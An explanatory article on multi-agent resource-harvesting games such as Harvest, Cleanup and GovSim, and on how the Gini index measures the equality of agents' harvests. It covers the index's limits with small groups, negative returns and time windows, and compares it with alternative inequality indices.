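# Equality and Efficiency in Multi-Agent Resource Harvesting: The Gini Index of Harvests

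## What is a harvesting game, and what counts as efficiency in it?

A harvesting game is a simulation in which several agents take units from a shared resource that grows back. The agents may be learning programs, language models or people, and the resource may be apples, fish or grass. Researchers use these games to study how groups manage things like fisheries and pastures. They look at how much the group took in total and how evenly its members shared it. Since 2017 they have usually measured evenness with the Gini index, a measure of inequality best known from statistics on income.

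### Common-pool resources and public goods

Fisheries, groundwater and grazing land are common-pool resources, which means that it is hard to keep people from using them and that whatever one person takes is lost to the others. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the stock of such a resource from its flow. The stock is the amount that exists now, such as the fish in a lake, and the flow is the new growth that people can take. The flow depends on the stock, so heavy harvesting today leaves less to harvest tomorrow.

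A harvester can gain by taking too much because the whole group shares the loss. Suppose five people fish a lake that holds 100 tons, and whatever they leave doubles each month up to that limit. Together they can take 50 tons a month forever. If one of them takes a 51st ton, the lake holds 98 tons next month instead of 100, so the group loses two tons to gain one. But if the five share the loss equally, the person who took the extra ton gains a ton and loses only 0.4. The other four have the same incentive. A sole owner of the lake would bear the whole two-ton loss and would stop at 50.

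Perolat and colleagues point out that taking more is typically the better choice for an individual, whatever the state of the stock. Someone who holds back gets nothing for it and still suffers from what the others take. Economists call the result the tragedy of the commons. Real communities often escape it by bargaining, seeking consensus and appealing to local officials.

The danger with a public good is that people will provide too little of it, rather than take too much as they might from a common pool. Whoever provides a public good gives something up, and everyone benefits, as when one farmer clears a ditch that drains the whole valley. A free-rider can exploit either situation by benefiting from other people's restraint or work without contributing. The distinction matters for agents that learn by trial and error, because restraint means not doing something, while providing a public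 good takes an action that an agent first has to discover.

### Three games

**Harvest** is the standard common-pool game. Agents walk around a grid and eat apples by stepping on them, earning a reward of 1 for each. The chance that an eaten apple grows back at each time step depends on how many apples remain within two squares. In the 2017 version, the chance is 0 with no apples nearby, 0.01 with one or two, 0.05 with three or four, and 0.1 with five or more. If the nearby apples remain, a gap in a dense patch therefore fills after ten steps on average, and a gap beside a single apple after a hundred. A patch that the agents have stripped bare stays empty until the episode (one play of the game, 1,000 steps long) ends and the map resets.

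Agents in Harvest can also fire a beam at one another. In the 2017 version, a hit removes the target from the game for 25 steps and changes nobody's score directly. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaced the removal with a fine of 50 points for the target, and the agent that fires loses 1 point. It also changed the regrowth odds, as did *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which presents a widely used suite of test games.

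| Chance of regrowth per step, by number of apples nearby | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Hughes and colleagues | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

An apple takes an average of 100 steps to regrow beside a single other apple in the oldest version, and 1,000 in the newest of the three. Apple totals from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same regrowth odds, map and number of agents.

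**Cleanup** is the standard public-good game. Agents again eat apples for a reward of 1, but the apples grow in an orchard whose water comes from a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. An agent that goes to clean the river gives up eating time, and whoever is standing in the orchard gets the apples. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) gives the growth rule as

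$$p_t = p_{\max}\cdot\frac{H_{\text{depletion}} - F_t}{H_{\text{depletion}} - H_{\text{abundance}}}$$

$F_t$ is the fraction of the river covered by waste at time $t$. No apples grow when $F_t$ is above $H_{\text{depletion}}$, and they grow at the full rate $p_{\max}$ when it is below $H_{\text{abundance}}$. If those thresholds are 0.4 and 0, for example, apples grow at half the full rate when waste covers a fifth of the river. In the version of Hughes and colleagues, new waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the river. Each episode starts with that much waste, so the agents have no apples to eat until one of them cleans the river. Selfish learners do poorly in this game. In the tests of *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an enlarged edition of the suite, only agents trained on a shared reward did significantly better in it than random play.

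**GovSim** is a game that language models play in words and numbers rather than on a grid. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built it around the lake described above. Five agents share a stock of up to 100 units for twelve months. Each month every agent states privately how much it wants, and the program carries out all the requests at once. If the requests add up to more than the stock, the program hands out the units one by one at random until they run out. The agents then learn what each of them took and discuss it freely. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100, but if it falls below 5, it collapses and the harvest ends permanently. The game has three versions, about fish, pasture and river pollution, which all use the same arithmetic.

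Researchers still use Harvest and Cleanup regularly. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses both games to test training methods that aim at fairness, and *Gossip Agents* (2026) uses Harvest as a test case for its work on reputation. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both games with hidden rules and had current language models play them.

### How an agent learns, and what its return is

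The agents in Harvest and Cleanup usually learn by reinforcement, which is trial and error guided by rewards. At each step an agent sees the part of the grid around it, picks an action (move, turn, stand still or fire) and receives a reward, normally 1 if it has just eaten an apple and 0 if not. In the 2017 experiments, a neural network estimated how much reward would follow each action in each situation, and after each experience the learning algorithm moved the estimate a little toward what had happened. The agents acted at random at first. Over training they came to pick the action with the highest estimate about nine times in ten and explored the rest of the time. Other papers use different algorithms based on the same principle.

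Each agent learns only from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. Later rewards also count for less. Perolat and colleagues discount a reward by 1% for each step of delay, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01. An agent that strips a patch gets its apples at once, but the resulting shortage comes much later, so the mistake is hard to learn from.

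An agent's return is the plain sum of its rewards over the episode:

$$R^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^i$$

where $r_t^i$ is the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. In the 2017 game the return equals the harvest, the number of apples the agent ate. Once there are fines the two can come apart. In the 2018 version, an agent that eats 60 apples and suffers one fine ends with a return of 10.

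### Four scores for the group

A rising return means that a single learner is learning well, but in a group it may mean very little. An agent whose harvest rises from 40 apples to 60 may belong to a group in which everyone gained, or it may have taken the extra 20 from its neighbours. Learning can even leave everyone with less. At one stage of training, the agents studied by Perolat and colleagues collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. Perolat and colleagues therefore proposed four scores for the group as a whole, and most later work has kept at least some of them.

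**Efficiency** is the total return of all $N$ agents divided by the length of the episode:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over episodes. If twelve agents eat 50 apples each in 1,000 steps, efficiency is 0.6 apples per step. The paper describes this as an average over players, but the formula divides by time. Dividing by either gives the same rankings as long as the number of agents and the number of steps stay fixed. Efficiency here measures only the size of the total harvest, unlike Pareto efficiency, the usual meaning in economics, which requires that nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

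A rate of apples per step has no built-in maximum, so we can't tell from it how much better the group could have done. For GovSim, Piatti and colleagues instead calculate efficiency by dividing the group's total harvest by the most it could take while keeping the stock full, which is 50 units a month for twelve months, or 600. A group that empties the lake in the first month gets 100 units and scores 16.7%. A group could exceed 600 by taking 50 units a month for eleven months and all 100 in the last. It would collect 650 units, but the formula would cap its score at 100%.

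**Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r_t^i > 0\right]$$

If the agents eat at a steady pace for all 1,000 steps, $S$ is about 500. If they eat at a steady pace but run out of apples at step 200, it is about 100. $S$ doesn't measure how much the agents eat, so a group whose members each ate a single apple at step 900 would get 900. It needs to be read alongside efficiency. So does the number of apples left on the map, which Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) use as a measure for Harvest in *SocialJax*. They found that agents trained to be altruistic sometimes left apples for others to pick, which raised the count and lowered the total harvest.

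**Peace** is the average number of agents in play at any moment, meaning agents that are not sitting out a time-out:

$$P = N - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t\right]$$

where $k_t$ is the number of agents in a time-out at step $t$. With twelve agents and 1,000 steps, 120 hits that each cost 25 steps bring peace down from 12 to 9. The score has no meaning in games without a time-out beam, and for Cleanup Hughes and colleagues counted the waste cells that the agents had cleaned instead.

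**Equality** is 1 minus the Gini index of the agents' returns, so a score of 1 means every agent got the same return.

### When is a game a social dilemma?

Some games with a shared resource create no conflict between the individual and the group. If apples grew back at once, for example, nobody would need to limit their harvest. To check whether a conflict exists, researchers draw a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who described it in 1973. They classify each strategy as cooperating or defecting, then plot an agent's payoff against $x$, the number of other agents that cooperate. The curve $C(x)$ shows the payoff if the agent cooperates, and $D(x)$ shows the payoff if it defects.

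In a simple version of the lake example, the lake lasts only two months. In the first month, a cooperator takes 10 tons and a defector takes 20. In the second, the five agents divide whatever the lake then holds. Each agent's payoff over both months, in tons, is as follows.

| Other agents that cooperate ($x$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of a cooperator, $C(x)$ | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
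| Payoff of a defector, $D(x)$ | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 |

The gap between the curves at a given $x$ is the amount an agent gains by defecting, which here is always 6 tons. The slope is the amount each other agent gains from one more cooperator, here 4 tons. Every agent does better by defecting, but if all five defect, they get 20 tons each instead of the 30 they would get if they all cooperated.

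Hughes and colleagues turn this picture into a definition. A game that unfolds over many steps, together with a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting ones (a policy is a complete way of playing), is a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions. In the notation above, for $N$ agents, they are:

1. Everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting: $C(N-1) > D(0)$.
2. Cooperating among cooperators beats cooperating alone among defectors: $C(N-1) > C(0)$.
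3. There is a reason to defect, which may be fear, greed or both. Fear means that defecting pays more when few others cooperate: $D(x) > C(x)$ for small $x$. Greed means that it pays more when many do: $D(x) > C(x)$ for large $x$.

The two-month lake meets all three conditions, and it involves both fear and greed. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if defecting is also the best choice in the short run. Harvest and Cleanup both fit, since the selfish act brings an immediate reward and the damage to the group builds up later.

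These games are too complicated for anyone to work out the curves on paper, so researchers have to produce cooperators and defectors and let them play. Hughes and colleagues produced them by changing the environment. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, and in Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues trained cooperators on a shared reward and each defector on its own reward. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues instructed each copy of the language model GPT-6-Luna to care either about the whole group or only about its own score.

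All three papers conclude that both games are social dilemmas, but they disagree on the shape of the Schelling curves. In the *SocialJax* version of open Harvest, a single defector does severe damage by eating the last apple of each patch, and an agent does best to cooperate if everyone else does, so the motive to defect is fear. With the language models of *OpenSocialJax*, an agent in Harvest gets more reward by defecting, whatever the others do. In Cleanup, both papers find that the motive is greed, but the trained agents need at least three cleaners before any apples grow, while a language model gets more reward by cooperating alone than by joining the defectors. The maps and rules differ between the two papers, and the language-model curves rest on only three runs for each mix of agents. Even so, the contrast shows that a Schelling diagram describes particular policies in a particular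 version of a game, so knowing that the game is Harvest is not enough to tell how strong the temptation to defect is.

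## How is the Gini index of harvests computed, and what can it not show?

Perolat and colleagues base their equality score on an index that the statistician Corrado Gini published in 1914. The index reduces a list of harvests to one number, which is 0 when all agents take the same amount and rises as their harvests become more unequal. It is simple to compute but easy to misread, especially in groups of five or ten agents.

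### Comparing every pair of agents

Let $x_i$ be the harvest of agent $i$ in a group of $N$ agents. The Gini index $G$ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents and divides the sum by $2N$ times the total harvest:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|x_i - x_j|}{2N\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i}, \qquad E = 1 - G$$

The double sum counts each pair twice, as $(i,j)$ and as $(j,i)$, and the 2 in the denominator corrects for this. By hand, it is quicker to count each pair once and divide by $N$ times the total.

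Suppose five agents harvest 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 apples, or 200 in all. The differences between the ten pairs are 10, 20, 30, 90, 10, 20, 80, 10, 70 and 60 apples, which add up to 400. So $G = 400/(5 \times 200) = 0.4$, and the equality score $E$ is 0.6. Two agents picked at random (possibly the same one twice) have harvests that differ by 32 apples on average, which is 80% of the mean harvest of 40 apples, and $G$ is half of that percentage.

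The sum of differences also shows which agents account for the inequality. Davies (2016), in *The Gini Coefficient and Personal Inequality Measurement*, uses "advantage" for an individual's differences from poorer people and "deprivation" for the differences from richer people. In the example, the agent with 100 apples has an advantage of 90 + 80 + 70 + 60 = 300, which is three-quarters of the group's 400. The agent with 10 apples has the largest deprivation, 150.

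The same index can also be calculated as an area using the Lorenz curve, which the economist Max Lorenz devised in 1905. The curve plots the agents' cumulative share of the total harvest, starting with the agent that harvested least.

| Poorest fraction of the agents | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their share of the total harvest | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 |

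If all harvests were equal, the curve would be a straight diagonal with an area of 0.5 under it. The area under the curve in the table is 0.3. $G$ is the area between the diagonal and the curve divided by the area under the diagonal, so it is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4 again.

### The largest possible value

Harvests are most unequal when one agent takes everything. If the total is $H$, that agent differs from each of the other $N-1$ agents by $H$, and the others don't differ from one another. Hence

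$$G_{\max} = \frac{(N-1)H}{N H} = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For five agents the maximum Gini index is 0.8, so $E$ can't fall below 0.2 as long as no harvest is negative. The minimum $E$ is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.08 for twelve. An equality score of 0.5 is therefore the worst possible result for two agents but near the middle of the range for twelve.

Multiplying $G$ by $N/(N-1)$ makes the maximum 1 for a group of any size. In the example, the corrected index is $0.4 \times 5/4 = 0.5$. *Headphones on the wire* (2017) recommends this step when the number of classes is small, and *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) includes it in the definition of a "normalised" Gini coefficient.

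Statisticians also use this factor to correct for small samples, which tend to have a lower $G$ than the large populations they are drawn from. *Mind the Income Gap* (2021) traces the factor $N/(N-1)$ to three earlier proposals for this correction. In a harvesting game, the researcher usually observes every agent and has no larger population to estimate, so the factor only rescales $G$.

The correction also has a drawback. De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019), in *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values*, point out that Gini's original formula had $N-1$ in the denominator, and that this version violates the principle of population, under which inequality should stay the same when two identical groups are combined. Two agents with harvests of 10 and 0 have an uncorrected $G$ of 0.5, and so do four agents with harvests of 10, 10, 0 and 0, but the corrected index is 1 for the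 pair and 0.67 for the four. The corrected version is therefore better for showing how close a group came to the maximum inequality possible for its size, and the uncorrected version is better for comparing the shares taken in groups of different sizes. Perolat and colleagues use the uncorrected version.

### A shortcut for two groups

Many outcomes in these games come close to a split into two groups, such as agents that eat and agents that clean. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the agents takes a share $s$ of the total harvest and divides it equally, and the other agents divide the rest equally. If the first group is the richer one, then

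$$G = s - p$$

The proof takes only a few steps. Each of the $pN$ richer agents harvests $sH/(pN)$, and each of the $(1-p)N$ poorer agents harvests $(1-s)H/((1-p)N)$. Agents within a group don't differ, so only pairs with one agent from each group matter. There are $p(1-p)N^2$ such pairs, and the difference in each is

$$\frac{H}{N}\left(\frac{s}{p}-\frac{1-s}{1-p}\right) = \frac{H}{N}\cdot\frac{s-p}{p(1-p)}$$

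The differences add up to $NH(s-p)$. Dividing by $NH$ leaves $s-p$.

If two of ten agents take 60% of the apples, for example, $G$ is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. In Cleanup, if two of five agents clean all the time and eat nothing, while the other three share the apples equally, $G$ is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. In any group split this way, $G$ is the fraction of agents that only clean.

With two groups, $G$ is also the share of the total harvest that would have to be redistributed to make everyone equal. Economists call this share the Hoover index. It is never larger than $G$, and the two differ when there are more than two levels of harvest. In the example with harvests from 10 to 100 apples, moving 60 apples from the richest agent to the others would equalise the group. That is 30% of the total, while $G$ is 0.4.

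### What kind of inequality the index measures

$G$ stays the same if agents swap harvests, so it cannot show which agent got which harvest. This property, called anonymity, is reasonable when all agents start out alike and have the same claim to the resource.

$G$ also stays the same if every harvest doubles, a property called scale invariance, but it changes if every harvest grows by the same amount. Adding $a$ to every value multiplies $G$ by $\mu/(\mu+a)$, where $\mu$ is the original mean (Vila and Saulo, 2025, *On the bias of the Gini estimator*). If each of the five agents in the example received 40 extra apples, $G$ would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, although the top agent would still have 90 more apples than the bottom one. A researcher who gives every agent a fixed bonus for finishing the episode therefore raises the equality score without changing the gaps between agents.

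Finally, $G$ falls if a richer agent gives something to a poorer one and their order stays the same. Economists call this requirement the Pigou-Dalton principle. If the agents stand in order of harvest, a gift of $d$ apples from the agent in place $i$ to the agent in place $j$ lowers $G$ by

$$\frac{2d\,(i-j)}{N H}$$

The effect of a transfer on $G$ depends on how many places apart the two agents rank, not on the size of the gap between their harvests. In the example, $G$ falls by 0.01 whether the agent with 100 apples gives 5 to the agent with 40 or the agent with 20 gives 5 to the agent with 10.

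For the same reason, $G$ responds only mildly to extreme values. *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) shows that, in large populations, a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5 has the same $G$ as every exponential distribution, 0.5. The Pareto distribution has a few enormous values that make its variance infinite, and extreme values are far rarer in an exponential distribution.

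### A free-rider or a deprived agent

Consider two groups of five agents that each harvest 50 apples. In the first, a free-rider takes 18 and the others take 8 each. In the second, one agent gets 2 and the others take 12 each. By the shortcut, $G$ is 0.36 − 0.2 = 0.16 for the first group and 0.96 − 0.8 = 0.16 for the second. Both groups have an equality score of 0.84, so a researcher can't tell from the score whether to curb a free-rider or help a deprived agent.

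The breakdown Davies proposes distinguishes the two groups. In one group, the free-rider has a total advantage of 40 apples, and each of its neighbours has a deprivation of 10. In the other group, one agent has a total deprivation of 40, and each of the others has an advantage of 10.

A single agent that gets nothing has little effect on $G$. If the others share the harvest equally, $G$ is only $1/N$, so in a group of ten the equality score is still 0.9. If one agent took everything, the score would fall to 0.1. A high equality score is therefore much better evidence that no agent is taking most of the harvest than that every agent is getting some of it.

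*Dispersion, Asymmetry and the Gini Index of Inequality* (Berrebi and Silber, 1987) proved that $G$ is at most 0.5 for any symmetric distribution, and that it can exceed 0.5 only if the distribution is skewed to the right, with a tail of large values. If $G$ is 0.7, some agents must have harvested far more than the rest, but a value such as 0.16 can come from either a symmetric or a skewed distribution.

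Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, object that indices like $G$ can give the same score to groups in which different agents, or different numbers of agents, are treated badly. They propose an alternative that counts only how far each agent falls outside a tolerance band around the mean. It then computes how much of this excess would have to move between agents for all of them to have the same amount.

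The new measure also fails to distinguish the two groups above. With a band of 20% around the mean of 10 apples, the free-rider and the deprived agent are each 6 apples outside the band and all the other agents are inside it, so the measure is the same for both groups. It can even be 0 for a very unequal pair. If one agent harvests 20 apples and the other none, both are equally far from the mean, so their excess is evenly spread. Nguyen and colleagues suggest splitting the measure into parts above and below the mean when the direction of the deviation matters, as it clearly does for harvests.

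### Harvests, returns and negative values

In games with fines or costs, $G$ can give different values for harvests and returns. Perolat and colleagues' formula uses returns, which equal harvests in their game.

With a fine of 50 points, as in the 2018 version of Harvest, either the $G$ of the harvests or the $G$ of the returns can be higher. Suppose five agents each eat 60 apples and one of them is fined. The harvests have a $G$ of 0, but the returns are 60, 60, 60, 60 and 10, with a $G$ of 0.16. If instead one agent eats 110 apples, the others eat 60 each, and the first agent is fined, the fine cancels that agent's extra 50 points. All the returns are then 60, with a $G$ of 0, but the apples are still divided unequally, with a $G$ of 0.11.

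Deducting points for work has a similar effect. If two agents in Cleanup eat 20 apples each and lose 15 points each for cleaning, while three others eat 40 apples each and do no cleaning, $G$ is 0.15 for the harvests and 0.32 for the returns. In many versions cleaning takes only time, and then neither figure includes the work or distinguishes an agent that ate little because it was cleaning from one that the others kept out of the orchard. The two figures can also differ without fines or deductions for work. The apples in *OpenSocialJax* are worth different numbers of points depending on their colour and ripeness, so agents that eat equally many apples may have unequal returns.

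Once returns can be negative, the index loses its usual range. For returns of 2 and −1, the total is 1 and the difference is 3, so

$$G = \frac{3}{2 \times 1} = 1.5, \qquad E = -0.5$$

For returns of −1 and −3, the total is −4 and the difference is 2, so

$$G = \frac{2}{2 \times (-4)} = -0.25, \qquad E = 1.25$$

Here two agents that both lost points score better than perfect equality, even though one lost three times as many as the other. If the returns are 1 and −1, the total is 0 and $G$ is undefined. When gains and losses nearly cancel, $G$ can become very large. For example, returns of 10 and −9 give a $G$ of 9.5 and an equality score of −8.5.

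*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) reports an average equality score of −3.06, with a range from −15.9 to 1.00, for one set of programs in a version of Cleanup where agents lose a point each time they use the cleaning beam. If the group's total is positive, a score below 0 proves that at least one agent ended with a loss. But the size of a negative score depends heavily on how close the total is to zero, so one or two runs can dominate an average.

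Economists have the same problem with incomes, since a business can lose money. De Battisti and colleagues describe two common remedies, replacing negative values with zeros and leaving out the people who have them. Both discard information and can make the distribution look far more equal. In their test on the capital gains of Italian households in 2014, 8.6% of the surveyed households had losses. $G$ was 3.38 for the full data, 0.84 with the losses replaced by zeros, and 0.83 with those households left out.

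Another remedy is to change the denominator so that the index stays between 0 and 1. One such index, first proposed by Chen, Tsaur and Rhai in 1982, has already served in a multi-agent game. Ho, Chow and Chau, in *Study of the Wealth Inequality in the Minority Game*, used it because their players gain a unit in each turn if they are on the smaller of two sides and lose one if they are not. But the index can reach its maximum for very different groups. Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi, in *Inequality measures and the issue of negative income*, therefore divide by the total of all gains and losses, counting the losses as positive numbers:

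$$G_P = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2(N-1)(T^{+}+T^{-})}$$

$T^{+}$ is the sum of the positive returns and $T^{-}$ is the size of the sum of the negative ones. This version reaches 1 only when one agent has all the gains and another has all the losses, or when there are only gains or only losses and one agent has them all. It also works when the total is zero or negative. Returns of 2 and −1 score 1, and returns of −1 and −3 score 0.5.

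De Battisti and colleagues compare the indices on groups of six. Their $G$ includes the small-group correction.

| Returns of the six agents | $G$ | Index of Chen, Tsaur and Rhai | $G_P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −2, −2, −2, 30 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| −10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 30 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −5, −3, −2, 1, 9, 20 | 1.64 | 1 | 0.82 |

As a rule of thumb, they suggest dropping negative values if these make up less than 1% of the data, setting them to zero if they make up 1% to 5%, and using $G_P$ otherwise. In a group of five, one agent with a negative return is already 20% of the data, so for harvesting games the rule nearly always selects $G_P$. They add that $G_P$ is suitable for comparing groups only if the groups have the same ratio of losses to gains. A simpler solution is to compute $G$ for the harvests, which are never negative, and list fines and costs separately.

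### Equal ruin and small harvests

Because the Gini index is scale invariant, a group that harvests very little can score as well as one that harvests plenty. In GovSim, five agents that each take 20 tons of fish in the first month empty the lake and end with 20 tons each. If they each take 10 tons a month for a year, they end with 120 tons each. Both groups have an equality score of 1. *Trust-ya* (Huang, Jung and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect in simulations of a betting game, where players can take coins from a central pile or give them to another player who may gamble them for more. When all the players only took coins for themselves, they ended up very equal but earned little.

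If nobody harvests anything, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Vila and Saulo follow a common convention and set $G$ to 0 in that case, which gives an equality score of 1. A Cleanup group whose members all clean and never eat therefore counts as perfectly equal.

When harvests are small but not zero, chance alone can produce a high $G$. If five agents find a single apple between them, $G$ has to be 0.8, however alike the agents are. If they find two, it is either 0.6 or 0.8. Vila and Saulo work out what to expect when each agent's count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. In a very large group of identical agents with a mean harvest of $\lambda$ apples,

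$$G = \frac{I_1(2\lambda) + I_0(2\lambda)}{e^{2\lambda}}$$

The numerator is the sum of two modified Bessel functions. Vila and Saulo's formula for small groups gives slightly lower values without its correction for group size.

| Mean harvest per agent | 1 apple | 10 apples | 100 apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G$ of a very large group of identical agents | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Average $G$ of five identical agents, uncorrected | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

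Five equally skilled agents that average one apple each would thus have an equality score of about 0.54 through luck alone. The real effect of chance in Harvest may be larger or smaller, because apples don't appear independently. They grow in patches, and each one eaten affects the rest. But the table roughly shows how much inequality to expect when no agent has an advantage.

In the Cleanup games of *OpenSocialJax*, the language models with the lowest returns also had the most unequal returns. Guo and colleagues warn that the Gini index is less reliable when agents eat few apples, so some of the extra inequality among these models may just result from small numbers. One could check this by comparing each group's $G$ with values from simulations that hand out the same number of apples at random.

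### The time window

Suppose one of two agents harvests 10 apples in an episode and the other harvests none, and in the next episode they swap. $G$ is 0.5 in each episode, the maximum for two agents. Over both episodes, each agent has 10 apples and $G$ is 0. If the same agent had taken all the apples both times, $G$ would have been 0.5 in each episode and overall.

Averaging $G$ over single episodes therefore can't distinguish taking turns from a lasting advantage, but comparing that average with $G$ for the whole period can. If the average weights each episode by its total harvest, pooling the episodes never gives a higher $G$. Gaps between agents cancel in the pooled harvests unless they favour the same agent each time, so the difference between the two values measures how much the agents' positions changed.

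Neither window is right in every case. Farmers who draw irrigation water on different days harvest very unequal amounts of water on any one day, and nobody would object. But equality over a year doesn't help someone who can't store food and has none for a month. Guo and colleagues compute the index within each trial and then average it over the five trials of an episode, so taking turns between trials would count as inequality in their results.

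Researchers can make a related mistake when they average over separate training runs. Suppose that in each of five runs, a different one of the five agents learns to take everything. $G$ is 0.8 in every run. But if researchers first average each numbered agent's harvests over the runs, the five averages are equal and the $G$ computed from them is 0. This doesn't mean the agents took turns, because "agent 1" is a different learner in each run. Researchers have to compute $G$ for each run before averaging.

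### Other indices

Nguyen and colleagues give formulas for four alternatives to the Gini index. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation $\sigma$ divided by the mean $\mu$. Jain's index, which engineers use for computer networks, rises with equality, unlike the Gini index, and equals 1 when equality is perfect. Theil's index comes from information theory. Atkinson's index has a parameter that determines how much weight it gives to the poorest, set here to one half. The last two columns of the table show the values of all these indices for the groups with the free-rider and the deprived agent.

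| Index | Formula | One of five takes everything | 18, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 2, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | as above | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Coefficient of variation | $\sigma/\mu$ | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Jain | $(\sum x_i)^2 / (N\sum x_i^2)$ | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Theil | $\frac{1}{N}\sum \frac{x_i}{\mu}\ln\frac{x_i}{\mu}$ | 1.61 | 0.069 | 0.111 |
| Atkinson | $1 - (\sum\sqrt{x_i})^2/(N^2\mu)$ | 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.067 |

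The coefficient of variation is closely related to the Gini index. *Measuring inequality in society-oriented Lotka--Volterra-type kinetic equations* (2025) explains that both summarise the differences between pairs relative to the mean, but the Gini index averages their absolute sizes and the coefficient of variation averages their squares. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. The coefficient of variation can also be computed with negative values as long as the mean isn't zero, though it too becomes huge when the mean is close to zero.

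Jain's index equals $1/(1+CV^2)$, where $CV$ is the coefficient of variation, so the two measures rank groups by equality in the same order. Multiplying Jain's index by the number of agents, $N$, gives the effective number of agents that share the harvest, which is 4.3 out of five for both groups in the table. Guo and colleagues calculate the same figure for cleaning work instead of food. Their effective number of cleaners is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does all the cleaning.

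Theil's and Atkinson's indices both rate the group with the deprived agent as more unequal. Theil's index also splits exactly into inequality between subgroups and inequality within them, which would suit a comparison of cleaners with eaters. Neither index works with negative values, and both ignore agents' identities, so they can't show whether the same agent is at the bottom every time. In small groups, the lowest harvest is a simpler guide to deprivation. It is 8 apples in the free-rider's group and 2 in the deprived agent's group.

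### What to report beside the index

A paper that reports $G$ or $E$ should also report the total harvest, preferably as a fraction of the most that the group could have taken sustainably. It should give the number of agents and state whether the index includes the small-group correction. It should also state whether it used harvests or returns, how it treated negative or zero totals, and over what period it added up each agent's harvest. If the agents harvested little, it should include the value expected from pure chance, for comparison, and the spread over separate runs.

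A paper can remove most of the remaining ambiguity by printing the harvests themselves. For a group of five or ten, a sorted list averaged over runs by rank (the lowest harvest of each run, then the second lowest, and so on) fits on one line. For example, the list "2, 12, 12, 12, 12" shows that one agent harvested far less than the other four, which its equality score of 0.84 does not show.

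## How do free-riding, restraint and exclusion make harvests unequal?

### Four ways to fish a lake

In GovSim, five agents can keep their lake full all year by taking 10 tons each per month. Suppose one of them free-rides by taking 20. The other four can offset this by cutting back to 7.5 tons each, or they can keep taking 10. Alternatively, all five may take 20. The table shows the results over twelve months, in tons.

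| Monthly catches | Months of fishing | Total harvest | Highest harvest | Lowest harvest | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take 10 | 12 | 600 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| One takes 20, four take 7.5 | 12 | 600 | 240 | 90 | 0.2 |
| One takes 20, four take 10 | 3 | 160 | 53 | 27 | 0.133 |
| All take 20 | 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If the four keep requesting 10 tons each, the group takes 60 tons in the first month, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. It takes 60 again in the second month, and the remaining 20 grow to 40. In the third month the agents request 60 tons but get only the last 40, which empties the lake. The table divides those 40 tons in proportion to the requests. The program of Piatti and colleagues would instead hand them out at random, ton by ton, and if each agent happened to get 8, $G$ would be 0.1. The program also uses whole tons, so a restrained agent would have to alternate between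 7 and 8.

When the other four cut back, the free-rider gains what they give up. Compared with equal shares, it takes 120 more tons over the year and each of them takes 30 fewer. If none of them cuts back, the free-rider ends the year with 53 tons, less than half of what it would have had by taking 10 a month.

The restrained agents still have good reason to accept the arrangement. Each gets 90 tons, compared with 27 if all four refuse to cut back. Even if only one of them returns to 10 tons a month, the lake is empty in the fifth month, and that agent ends up with about 45. Taking more increases an agent's total only near the end of the year, when there is little future growth left to protect. An unequal division can therefore last, because the agents with smaller shares would get even less if they ended it.

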